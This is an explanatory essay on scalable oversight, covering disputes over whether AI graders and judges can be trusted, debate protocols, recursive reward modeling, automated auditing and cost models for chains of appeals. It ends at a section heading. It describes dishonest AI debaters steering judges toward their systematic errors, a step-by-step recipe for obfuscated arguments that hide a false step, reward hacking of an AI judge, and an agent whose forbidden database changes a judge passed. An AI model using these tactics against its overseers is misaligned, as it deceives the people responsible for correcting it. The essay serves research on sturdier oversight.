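# Limiting the cost of disputes about whether the checker can be trusted in AI oversight

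## How an oversight scheme ends up arguing about its own checker

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor could not fully check alone. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The usual remedy is to break a hard judgment into easier ones, often with the help of other AI systems. Every scheme of this sort has a checker, meaning a person, model or procedure whose verdict settles a question (papers also use "verifier" and "judge"). Checkers make mistakes, and anyone who loses by a verdict has a reason to point that out. Somebody must then rule on the checker, and whoever loses that ruling can make the same complaint about it. Unless something stops it, the argument can use more resources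 than the original question was worth.

A joint exercise in the summer of 2025 shows how such an argument could start. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and OpenAI (2025) published its findings. One test put 60 forbidden questions to each model, in about 20 disguised versions per question, and a grading model scored the answers for harmfulness. The scores made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 look somewhat easier to trick than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In one prompt, a landlord claimed to despise babies, old people and people with disabilities, and asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria such as rental history and advised applying them equally to everyone. OpenAI's staff then reviewed many of the failures by hand and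 concluded that the grader's errors explained most of the gap between the two companies' models.

OpenAI caught these errors itself, so no dispute arose. But suppose Anthropic had raised the objection and OpenAI had stood by its grader. OpenAI would be reporting a flaw in Anthropic's model, Anthropic would be replying that the grader had invented it, and staff at either company who reviewed the case would have an interest in the outcome. The landlord case is also hard to judge. A strict reader could side with the grader, since the landlord had announced a wish to discriminate and Opus 4 supplied respectable criteria to cite. A third reader would have to decide whether the grader was reliable, and the losing company could then question that reader's reliability.

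### Three schemes and their checkers

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents argue in a zero-sum game before a human judge. Both agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind, so the judge has to assess only a single line of argument and can ignore everything else about the two places. The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, a judge could in principle settle questions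 far beyond their own ability.

The judge is also the obvious target for a losing side. Irving and his coauthors worried that people might cling to their existing beliefs or fail to follow an argument built on unfamiliar concepts. Their one experiment used a weak image classifier as the judge, which saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, chosen by two debating programs. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9%. However, the lies that still worked clustered on particular digits. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, whereas the mistakes with random pixels were more scattered. A debater that plays to win will find the judge's systematic errors, the ones it repeats on a given kind of question, and steer toward them.

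Human judges also make confident mistakes. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) described judges who practiced for months on questions about long stories they had not read. They were about 84% accurate and confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. Anyone who lost a debate before such a judge could cite that error rate. Human time is also expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates. The loser could then also contest whether the model's verdict matches what the human would have decided.

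Recursive reward modeling spreads the checking over a series of AI assistants. In ordinary reward modeling, a person rates an AI agent's behavior, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the agent trains to score well on the reward model. This doesn't work when the person can't evaluate the result. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training a first agent on tasks that a person can rate unaided, using it to help the person rate a second agent on harder tasks, and so on, with the person doing a smaller share of the work at each step. To train an agent that writes novels, for instance, the person would rely on assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and track character development.

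Here the checker is a person plus several layers of assistants, and a critic can attack any layer. For example, if an assistant summarizes a novel's plot for the person judging it, a critic can argue that the summary may have left out a chapter that ruins the book. If the assistants together overlook some aspect of the task, the new agent may push that aspect in any direction. A reward model can also be wrong without appearing so. Leike and his coauthors reproduced an Atari result in which the score a frozen reward model gave an agent rose while the agent's real game score collapsed. They left open whether one assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent, or whether good training could reduce them.

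In an AI-assisted audit, AI systems gather or grade the evidence about another AI system. Anthropic released Petri, a set of tools for this, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Anthropic describes it, a researcher writes starting instructions, and an "auditor" model then tests the target model in simulated situations. The auditor can invent tools, fake their results, rewind the conversation and even write the opening of the target's reply. A "judge" model scores the transcripts. The main reason to use AI for this work is to save labor. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used AI reviewers to search its test transcripts for cheating because there were far too many for people to read.

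A developer who dislikes an audit's result can say that the judge model misread the transcript, or that the scenario was so artificial that the target recognized it as a test. An auditor can also miss problems. In one Anthropic experiment, the automated auditor working alone found only one of three saboteur models. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing? (2026)*, practitioners who tried auditing agents asked how reliable the failure-detecting agent was and why another agent had chosen its probes. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. That may reassure people who distrust Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether the judge model scores transcripts correctly.

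### Disputes about the answer and disputes about the checker

A dispute over whether Opus 4 helped a landlord discriminate is a first-order dispute, meaning that it concerns the matter under review. A dispute over whether OpenAI's grader can tell a careful answer from a harmful one is a meta-dispute, because it concerns whether the checker is reliable or has any right to decide. The two are easily confused because a failed test is evidence against both the model and the test. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models (2026)* separates them explicitly by instructing its AI auditor to decide whether a failure reveals a fault in the benchmark rather than in the agent that took it.

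The separation matters because the two disputes need different evidence. The landlord exchange is a page long, and a reader can form a view of it in minutes. To show that a grader is unreliable, someone has to collect its verdicts on many similar questions and compare them with answers that both sides accept, if such answers exist. A successful attack on a grader also casts doubt on every verdict it has given, yet it doesn't settle the original question, because an unreliable grader may still have been right about this answer. Such an attack can appeal to a party with a weak case because the same objection works against any unwelcome verdict.

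Many objections to the checker have merit. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, reported on the AI graders that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI products for schools. At first only 0.6% of the graders' flags were right, so someone who disputed every flag would have been right 99.4% of the time. Changes to the graders raised the share of correct flags to 49%, so the same person would still have been right about half the time.

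Sometimes a checker gives people grounds to challenge it by contradicting itself. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge an AI response that encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The model found a violation when it applied only the rule on regulated advice, but none when it applied a long rulebook containing the same rule. All the models they tested became less consistent as the rulebook grew, nearly always by becoming more lenient. A developer and an auditor who disagreed about a response could therefore each cite a verdict from the same judge.

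Disputes over a checker's right to decide are less technical, and an evaluator could lose one even with a perfect grader. One was under way in the fall of 2026. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control over what outside reviewers could make public, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic replied that reviewers it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to sign off on reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details without approving whole reports, and that reviewers can disclose large cuts.

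### The chain, the circle and the stopping point

The difficulty is much older than AI. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek skeptic of the second or third century CE, recorded an argument traditionally credited to an earlier skeptic named Agrippa. If we ask someone to justify a belief, then to justify that justification, and so on, the reasons may go on forever, they may circle back to the original belief, or the person may stop at a reason without defending it. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma, or the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

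In oversight, the endless chain is a regress of checkers, in which a second model grades the grader, a person reviews the second model, and so on. Irving and colleagues proposed debate with a version of this regress in mind. If people can't judge an answer, an AI system can point out its flaws, but people may be unable to judge the flaws either, and "flaws of flaws can have flaws." Debate cuts this short by following one line of objections for a limited number of turns. However, the limit applies only to arguments about the answer. The judge can't be trusted to rule on a complaint about its own bias, so somebody outside the debate has to.

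Assurance about a checker is circular when it comes from the checker itself or from something very like it. Leike and colleagues noted that the agents in their scheme might share parameters or even be copies of one agent in different roles. That saves money, but a copy is likely to have the same blind spots. People can also introduce this circularity by accident when they test a grader by asking it the same thing twice. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied a judge model on simulated airline and retail tasks. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's built-in scoring only 56.2% of the time. In 11 runs the agent under test made a forbidden change to a database, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. Contradictory verdicts show that a judge was wrong at least once, but consistent verdicts may just repeat the same mistake.

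Most working schemes take the remaining option and stop at some checker without further argument. Debate stops at the human judge. Recursive reward modeling starts from ratings that a person gives unaided. Leike and his coauthors compared the case for trusting the whole series of agents to a proof by induction, in which the later agents are sound if the first one is and each step keeps errors within bounds. They assumed, without proof, that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. The scoring procedure in *OmniStepBench (2026)*, a benchmark for AI agents, stops one level higher. Fixed rules flag suspicious scores, and a "meta-judge" from a different model family either sets each flagged score to zero or leaves it alone. The meta-judge's decisions can't be appealed, and because it can only lower scores, it can't correct one that the original judge set too low.

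A philosopher who wants a justified belief may find all three branches unacceptable. An overseer is in a somewhat easier position, because they need a decision by some date and can accept a stopping point that nobody has proved sound, if it is right often enough and doesn't take too many resources to reach.

### What a chain of challenges costs

A simple model makes the cost side more precise. Let the first ruling cost c. Suppose the losing party challenges each ruling with probability p, and that each new ruling costs r times as much as the one before. The second ruling happens with probability p and costs rc, so it adds prc to the expected total. The third adds (pr)²c, and the sum is

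c + prc + (pr)²c + (pr)³c + … = c/(1 − pr)

as long as pr is less than 1. If pr is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

If r = 2, each ruling costs twice as much as the last. When parties challenge 30% of rulings (p = 0.3), pr is 0.6 and the expected total is 2.5c. A question worth only 2c to the overseer is then not worth opening, even though the first ruling alone costs c. The expected total rises to 5c when p is 0.4 and 10c when p is 0.45. At p = 0.5 it has no bound, even though the average dispute ends after two rulings and practically none go past twenty. Each further ruling is half as likely as the last but costs twice as much, so every level adds another c to the expected total, and most of that total comes from rare, very long disputes.

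A cap on the number of rulings keeps the total cost finite. The table still uses r = 2 and gives costs in multiples of c. Its last column shows the total cost when the loser challenges every ruling until the cap is reached.

| Most rulings allowed | Expected cost, p = 0.3 | Expected cost, p = 0.5 | Cost if every ruling draws a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 3 | 7 |
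| 5 | 2.31 | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 10 | 1,023 |
| No cap | 2.5 | No bound | No bound |

The model is crude because it treats p as a constant, while a party's willingness to challenge depends on what it stands to gain and how bad the last ruling was. A developer who profits from delay may challenge everything, which makes p equal to 1. Without a cap, the total is then finite only if each ruling costs less than the one before (at r = 0.5, the total is 2c). There is also no reason for r to stay the same from level to level. Moving from a grading model to a human reader probably raises the cost by much more than a factor of two, if CAISI's experience with transcripts is typical.

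Keeping the cost down is also only half the job, because a bound can fail in two ways. It can stop too early, on a wrong ruling. Im also tried a stronger judge on the 11 runs with forbidden changes, and it still passed 6 of them. An overseer who allowed one appeal, to that judge, would have closed those six cases with the wrong answer. (A simple rule that compared the expected changes with the actual ones caught all 11, so a better stopping point need not be a more powerful model.)

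The other failure is a bound loose enough for one party to exhaust the other with challenges. Under a cap of five rulings, a determined party can run up a bill of 31c, which a large developer may easily afford and a small evaluator may not be able to pay. A similar problem arises in debates. According to AISI, dishonest debaters in earlier experiments with people could win through ambiguous language or through obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are very hard to find. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts (2023)* dealt with confusing debates by letting judges answer with low confidence. That protects the judge from a confident mistake but leaves the question open, which may be all a stalling party wanted. Tightening the cap makes exhaustion harder but also makes a wrong final ruling more likely.

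Researchers and lawyers have developed five main answers. One is to narrow the dispute, so that each challenge leaves a question that is smaller and easier to settle than the last. Another is to design the scheme so that it still gives the right result when some share of the checker's verdicts are wrong. Overseers can also check the checker a fixed number of times and put their effort into making those few checks good. They can put a price on challenges and bad rulings, for example by requiring a bond, a deposit that a party loses if its claim fails. Or, like courts and arbitrators, they can adopt a procedural rule that settles in advance who has the last word and which side loses if the question stays undecided.

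## Narrowing the dispute to one small question

Suppose an AI system writes a large change to a company's software and a second AI system reviews it. The reviewer objects that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function through that input and defends the result. The reviewer then points to a single line that calls a library (code that other people maintain) and argues that the library doesn't behave as the author assumes. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version from the documented one. A human judge can now settle the dispute by looking up a version number. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) used this example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to show how the judge can settle a debate without understanding the whole change.

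Narrowing the dispute also limits how the loser can object to the judge. At the start, the author's side could object that the judge isn't a good enough programmer to assess the code, which may well be true. By the end, the only relevant objection is that the judge can't read a version number. On this view, the checker needs to be reliable only on the question the two sides have isolated, not in general.

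Narrowing a dispute to one small question works only if the debater who is right can find the other side's mistake with reasonable effort and the checker then rules correctly on it. Most of the theory is about how much effort it takes to find the mistake.

### Two servers and a referee

The simplest version comes from research on outsourced computing. A client with a weak computer asks several companies to run a long calculation on their servers. If the answers differ, the client can't rerun the calculation to see which is right, and a majority vote is unreliable if attackers control most of the servers. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), showed how the client can still find the correct answer as long as one server is honest.

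*VerSum*, by van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, describes the method, which is a binary search. Two servers start from the same program and input but end with different answers, so they must first disagree at some step. The client asks both for the state of the calculation at the halfway point. If the two states match, the servers diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The client keeps halving until one step is left, carries out that step itself, and from then on ignores the server that got it wrong. A calculation of a trillion steps needs about 40 rounds. The servers don't have to send their whole memory each time, because a short digital fingerprint of it is enough to stop them from changing their claims later.

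Canetti and his coauthors built a prototype called Quin that handled ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers. VerSum adapted the idea to calculations over the Bitcoin transaction log, which was 14 gigabytes in early 2014. One VerSum server could answer 4,000 queries a second. Other designs add a bond to the same game, so a server caught giving a false answer also loses money.

Here the client is the checker, and a losing server has little room to dispute the ruling, because the last question is a single machine step with one right answer. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the approach to judging how good a black-box model is, which is closer to AI oversight. Two powerful provers compete to inform a weaker learner, and one of them is honest. The provers may have more computing power than the learner, access to the right answers, or knowledge of the models. With their help, the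 learner can assess the models more accurately and with much less work than it could alone. In principle, two parties who disagree about which of two AI graders is better could narrow their dispute in the same way.

### Cross-examination

Arguments in ordinary language are harder to pin down than calculations. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics problems before lay judges. Dishonest debaters would make a vague statement and later claim whichever meaning suited them. The paper's remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can question that copy later, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent has attacked. A dishonest debater therefore has to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself in front of the judge.

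Theorists call this cross-examination and usually study an idealized form of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes this form. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of the reasoning behind an answer. The other, Bob, picks one step he claims is wrong and lists the earlier steps it depends on. The judge reads only the disputed step and the ones Bob listed. Alice wins if the disputed step follows from the others, and otherwise Bob wins.

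A small logic circuit shows why Alice can't hide a false answer. Gate 1 outputs 1 if inputs a and b are both 1. Gate 2 outputs 1 if c or d is 1. Gate 3 gives the final answer, which is 1 if gates 1 and 2 both output 1. Let a, b and d be 1 and c be 0, so every gate should output 1. Suppose Alice wants the answer to be 0. If she writes 0 for gate 3 alone, Bob points to gate 3, whose inputs are both 1. If she makes gate 3 look right by writing 0 for gate 1, Bob points to gate 1, whose inputs are also both 1. Alice can move the false step to another gate but can't remove it, because the inputs are fixed and determine the correct output of every gate.

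How much does the judge have to read? Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked this out for circuits of any size. With s gates, Bob needs log₂(s) bits to name one of them. The judge reads those bits, then Alice's value for that gate and for its two inputs, which makes

log₂(s) + 3

bits in all. A circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰) requires 23 bits, and one of about a billion gates requires 33.

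Their main theorem is more general. They define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict, given that one debater is honest. They prove that the problems for which this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length are exactly those in a class called PSPACE/poly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The "/poly" means that the computer may also use a moderate amount of fixed advice for each length of input. Irving and colleagues had already shown that debates of moderate length before an efficient judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. So if a debate can settle a question at all, it can do so with a judge who reads very little of it. For an input of a million bits, the 2026 paper gives a figure of around 20 bits, which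 assumes a circuit not much larger than the input. If the circuit's size were the cube of the input's length, the formula would give 63.

In an ordinary debate, the judge might have to read the whole transcript and do a lot of work to reach a verdict. In the proof, Alice does that work instead. She writes out what the judge would compute, gate by gate, and Bob can point to an error in it. This turns a dispute about how the judge should have processed the debate into another small question. However, it only works if both sides know the judge's procedure exactly, and it only settles whether the procedure was applied correctly. If the judge is a language model that tends to wrongly reject careful answers, Alice and Bob can agree on every step of its computation and still disagree about whether to trust it.

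The judge's reading cannot be reduced much further. If a problem's answer depends on all n bits of its input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits. Choosing at random what to read, and accepting an error rate of up to one in three, can lower this minimum by at most about three bits. These figures exclude the work of Alice, who still has to write down a million values, and Bob, who has to find the false one. The theorem assumes that both have unlimited computing power, which no real AI system has.

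### Debaters with limited computing power

Unlimited computing power for the debaters is a bad assumption for a safety scheme, because an honest AI system might then have to search through every possible answer to win. Doubly-efficient debate, described in a 2024 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, drops this assumption for the honest debater. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater can win in roughly T log T steps, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is called "doubly efficient" because the judge also has little work to do.

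The paper also allows for human judgment, which it treats as an oracle, meaning a source that answers questions but that nobody can look inside. An argument may depend on thousands of such answers. In the basic protocol, the AI debaters predict what people would say at each point, and a real person rules only on the step that Bob disputes. Famous earlier results about checking a single untrusted prover no longer hold once a calculation includes such an oracle, but competition between two debaters makes efficient checking possible again.

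People also disagree with one another, so the paper gives a version in which the oracle's answers are random. Its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one study out, estimating that three quarters of people would agree it has such a flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at that one study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

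This version requires that tiny changes in people's answers not change the final result much. The average of a population's yes-or-no answers meets that condition, but whether the number of yeses is odd or even doesn't, since one person's change of mind reverses it. A number K measures how sensitive the result is, and the number of human answers per debate grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With the constants printed in the protocol, one ruling would still take about 20 million human answers even at K = 1, so the result proves that such a bound exists, but the bound is too large to use in practice.

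The larger burden falls on Alice, who has to write out the complete argument. In the software example, she would have to explain in advance how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. The original debate was appealing because the two sides could skip nearly all of this and expand only the disputed branch.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Skipping most of the argument is risky because the honest debater may not know which branch to attack. In their physics experiments, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build what they called an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

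Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Computers can quickly prove that such a number has factors without finding any. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that it has none by picking some number X and claiming that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which, because reliably telling which would make it possible to factor the number. If the honest debater guesses which range contains a factor, the dishonest one splits that range in two, and the honest debater again can't tell which claim is false.

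The researchers also gave a general recipe. To defend a false claim P, pick a statement Q that is about 50% likely to be true. Then argue for two claims:

- Q implies P.
- If Q implies P, then P is true.

Together, the two claims prove P. Since P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether Q is true. If Q is hard to settle, the honest debater can't tell which claim to attack. Whichever one they choose, the dishonest debater can defend it the same way, using a new statement. Each round doubles the number of claims in the full argument but leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw.

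This defeats the narrowing strategy even if the checker makes no mistakes. The judge may rule correctly on every small question that comes up and still reach the wrong verdict, because the question that mattered never came up.

Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA example would be a problem in a real debate, because the honest side could explain that factoring is known to be hard, so failing to find a flaw proves little. They worried more about the physics problems, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying and saw no feature that distinguished them from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long. Two that they mapped out had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument expanded, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about individual claims to side with the honest debater. An expert might sense that an opponent's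 approach was needlessly messy, but that sense comes from having solved many similar problems and is difficult to pass on to a lay judge.

A judge could refuse all long arguments that depend on every step, but that would reject many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can only support arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. That covers arguments short enough to check and robust arguments, which fail only if they contain many errors. Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write everything down, which again limits it to arguments of manageable length. Later protocols are designed mainly for robust arguments.

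### Putting odds on each claim

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in July 2026, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the question into a few smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

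In the next round, Alice splits the chosen claim into parts, and Bob puts odds on each. Alice scores if the new odds imply that Bob's earlier estimate was wrong in the direction she named. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's odds. The stakes grow each round, so an honest Alice who finally exposes a wrong estimate wins back more than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

Obfuscation gains Alice very little under these rules. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can give each part a 10% chance of being the false one. Those odds are fair given what anyone knows, so Alice can't profit by betting against them, and they still imply that the whole argument fails. Brown-Cohen and his coauthors prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computing power can produce odds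 that Alice can't tell from the truth. The bound on that extra power includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 32,768 for five parts and about a billion for ten.

Some honest arguments can fail under this approach. If an argument needs all of its many parts to be true, Bob can defeat it by giving each part a slightly low probability. The method therefore requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable at a given step if, whenever each part has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρε of changing. When ρ is small, small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. An honest Alice will lose on average unless she has at least one stable way to make her case. But a dishonest Alice gains nothing from instability, so the requirement limits which truths the method can establish without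 making falsehoods easier to establish. One proposal for mathematical claims, which tend to be delicate, is for debaters to give proofs that a computer can check.

The definition of stability also had to change after publication, because the original preprint used conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are now coauthors.

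Even the corrected theorem is weaker than one would like. It describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply. Bob can beat any dishonest strategy Alice commits to, but he may need a different reply for each one, so he has no single honest method to follow against all of them. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Training should push Alice toward correct answers on nearly all of them, but the judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate.

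Training may not reach this equilibrium in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents in prover-estimator games and found that the agents settled into degenerate strategies. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, while others ended in a stalemate that conveyed no information.

### Letting Bob object that an argument is fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes stability something Bob can test during the debate. Its protocol gives Bob a new way to win, by showing that Alice's argument depends too much on single judgments. The protocol works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate and is easier to follow.

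Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining smaller answers into a larger one (a majority vote, for example), on the number of levels d, and on a sensitivity limit ρ. Then:

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. Alice splits it into q smaller questions and answers all of them. If those answers don't produce the main answer under the agreed rule, Alice loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in Alice's smaller answers. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
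4. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller questions at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate returns to step 2 for that question.
5. After d levels, a human judge answers the one question that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

Consider an AI agent that does research in social science. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and both sides accept that it is if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 of them, or two thirds, qualify. If most of the papers don't qualify, at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't have to know which ones, because a paper picked at random from the 66 has at least a 17 in 66 chance of exposing a false claim, which is just over a quarter. In fractions, Alice's false claims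 cover at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all papers, which is 1/4 of the 2/3 she cites. The sensitivity ρ is the inverse of that 1/4 chance, which is 4.

Now suppose Alice claims only 50 of the 99. A single bad paper would reverse the majority, so Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The sensitivity is 50, which exceeds the limit of 4, so Alice loses immediately. The table applies the same calculation to other claims.

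| Papers Alice claims, out of 99 | Fewest false claims if the majority is really against her | Chance that one random check hits a false claim | Sensitivity | Result with a limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 | Alice loses |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 | Alice loses |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 | Alice loses |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | Debate continues |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 | Debate continues |
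| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 | Debate continues |

Alice loses with 50 papers even if all 50 are sound. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. That seems reasonable for a literature review, but it means Alice can't establish some true claims unless she finds a sturdier argument for them. Padding the count is risky. If Alice has 50 good papers and claims 66, she is wrong about 16 of them, and each random check has a 24% chance of hitting one.

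For combining rules other than a majority vote, Bob uses fractional block sensitivity to choose among Alice's smaller answers. A set of these answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each answer i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, making the total weight as small as possible while ensuring that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. This minimum total is the fractional block sensitivity. Bob then picks each answer with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total.

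If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all of her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block and their weights add up to at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, because otherwise Alice would already have lost. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of selecting a false answer. If he does, Alice has to defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies one level down. Over d levels, the chance of catching Alice is at least 1/ρᵈ.

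With ρ = 4 and five levels, that chance is 1 in 1,024. If each question splits into 99 smaller ones, the full argument has 99⁵ questions at the bottom, or about 9.5 billion, too many for a judge to go through. Repeating the debate about 4,700 times is enough to catch a false claim with 99% probability. In each debate, Alice answers at most 495 smaller questions and the human makes at most one judgment. Alice's answers total roughly 2.3 million, about 4,000 times fewer than the bottom level of the full argument would require. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment here, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion questions.

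This limits obfuscation but doesn't eliminate it. If a conclusion needs 99 claims to be true at once, its sensitivity is 99 and Alice loses. A conclusion that needs only two claims has a sensitivity of 2, which is within a limit of 4, so the logic recipe that Barnes and Christiano described would pass step 3. But each conclusion in that recipe rests on only two claims, so hiding one false claim among 1,024 takes ten levels. Bob would catch it about once in every 1,024 debates. Overseers can run that many debates, but at 30 levels they would need about a billion. The overseer chooses how deep and how sensitive an argument may be, and that choice determines how many debates are needed.

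The guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning an honest Alice with a sturdy argument wins whatever Bob does, and an honest Bob can follow the same published method against any Alice. The authors expect this to make training more stable but report no experiments.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose an argument has d levels, every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and every question at the bottom is different. Then the judge and an honest Bob must together consult human judgment at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ times to keep the error rate to ε. At ρ = 4, five levels and a 1% error rate, that is 1,004 times. This count includes Bob's predictions of what people would say, so the single human judgment in doubly-efficient debate doesn't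 contradict the bound. The proof relies on a set of bottom-level answers that the judge and Bob rarely examine but that would reverse the conclusion if they changed. When the sensitivity is high, such a set always exists, and the judge and Bob can hardly tell the original answers from the changed ones.

The bound applies only if human judgment is a black box, meaning that debaters can question it but can't see how it works. Mathematicians have found far more powerful ways to check a calculation when they can use its code. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could use the code behind a person's judgment this way, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

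### The question that remains

Each of these protocols leaves one small question that someone has to answer correctly. The version number in the software example is easy to settle because anyone can look it up, but other disputes may not narrow to anything so simple. When OpenAI's grader failed Claude Opus 4 for giving a prejudiced landlord a list of lawful criteria for tenants, the two sides could have agreed on every fact in the exchange and still disagreed about the original question of whether the list was harmful.

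Experiments suggest that the judge's ability matters even when debate narrows the task. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues to the judge without an opponent. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate beat consultancy only if the judge was above a certain level of capability. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, studied models trained against an AI judge on mathematics. When a model trained directly on the judge's scores, its scores kept rising while its real accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Debate training reduced the problem, so an opponent does make a judge's weaknesses harder to exploit.

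The theorems avoid the issue by defining whatever the human answers at the last step as the truth. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledged in 2024 that the real oracle is likely to be flawed, and they left open whether debate could still work if it answers some questions wrongly. A low average error rate offers less protection than it seems to, because a dishonest Bob can choose which branches to follow instead of picking them at random, as an honest Bob does. A judge who errs on one question in a million would get about 9,500 of the 9.5 billion bottom-level questions in the example above wrong, and a Bob who can predict one of those errors could lead an honest Alice to it.

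## Designing for a checker who is sometimes wrong

An honest debater who loses because of a judge's rare mistake could protest that the judge is unreliable on that question. The opponent would deny it, and someone would then have to examine the judge. But the two sides can disagree about which of the judge's answers are wrong and still agree that few are. Several researchers have tried to build oversight on that weaker agreement. They fix in advance the fraction ε of the judge's answers that may be wrong, and accept a conclusion only if it would hold no matter which answers those were.

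### An allowance for the judge's errors

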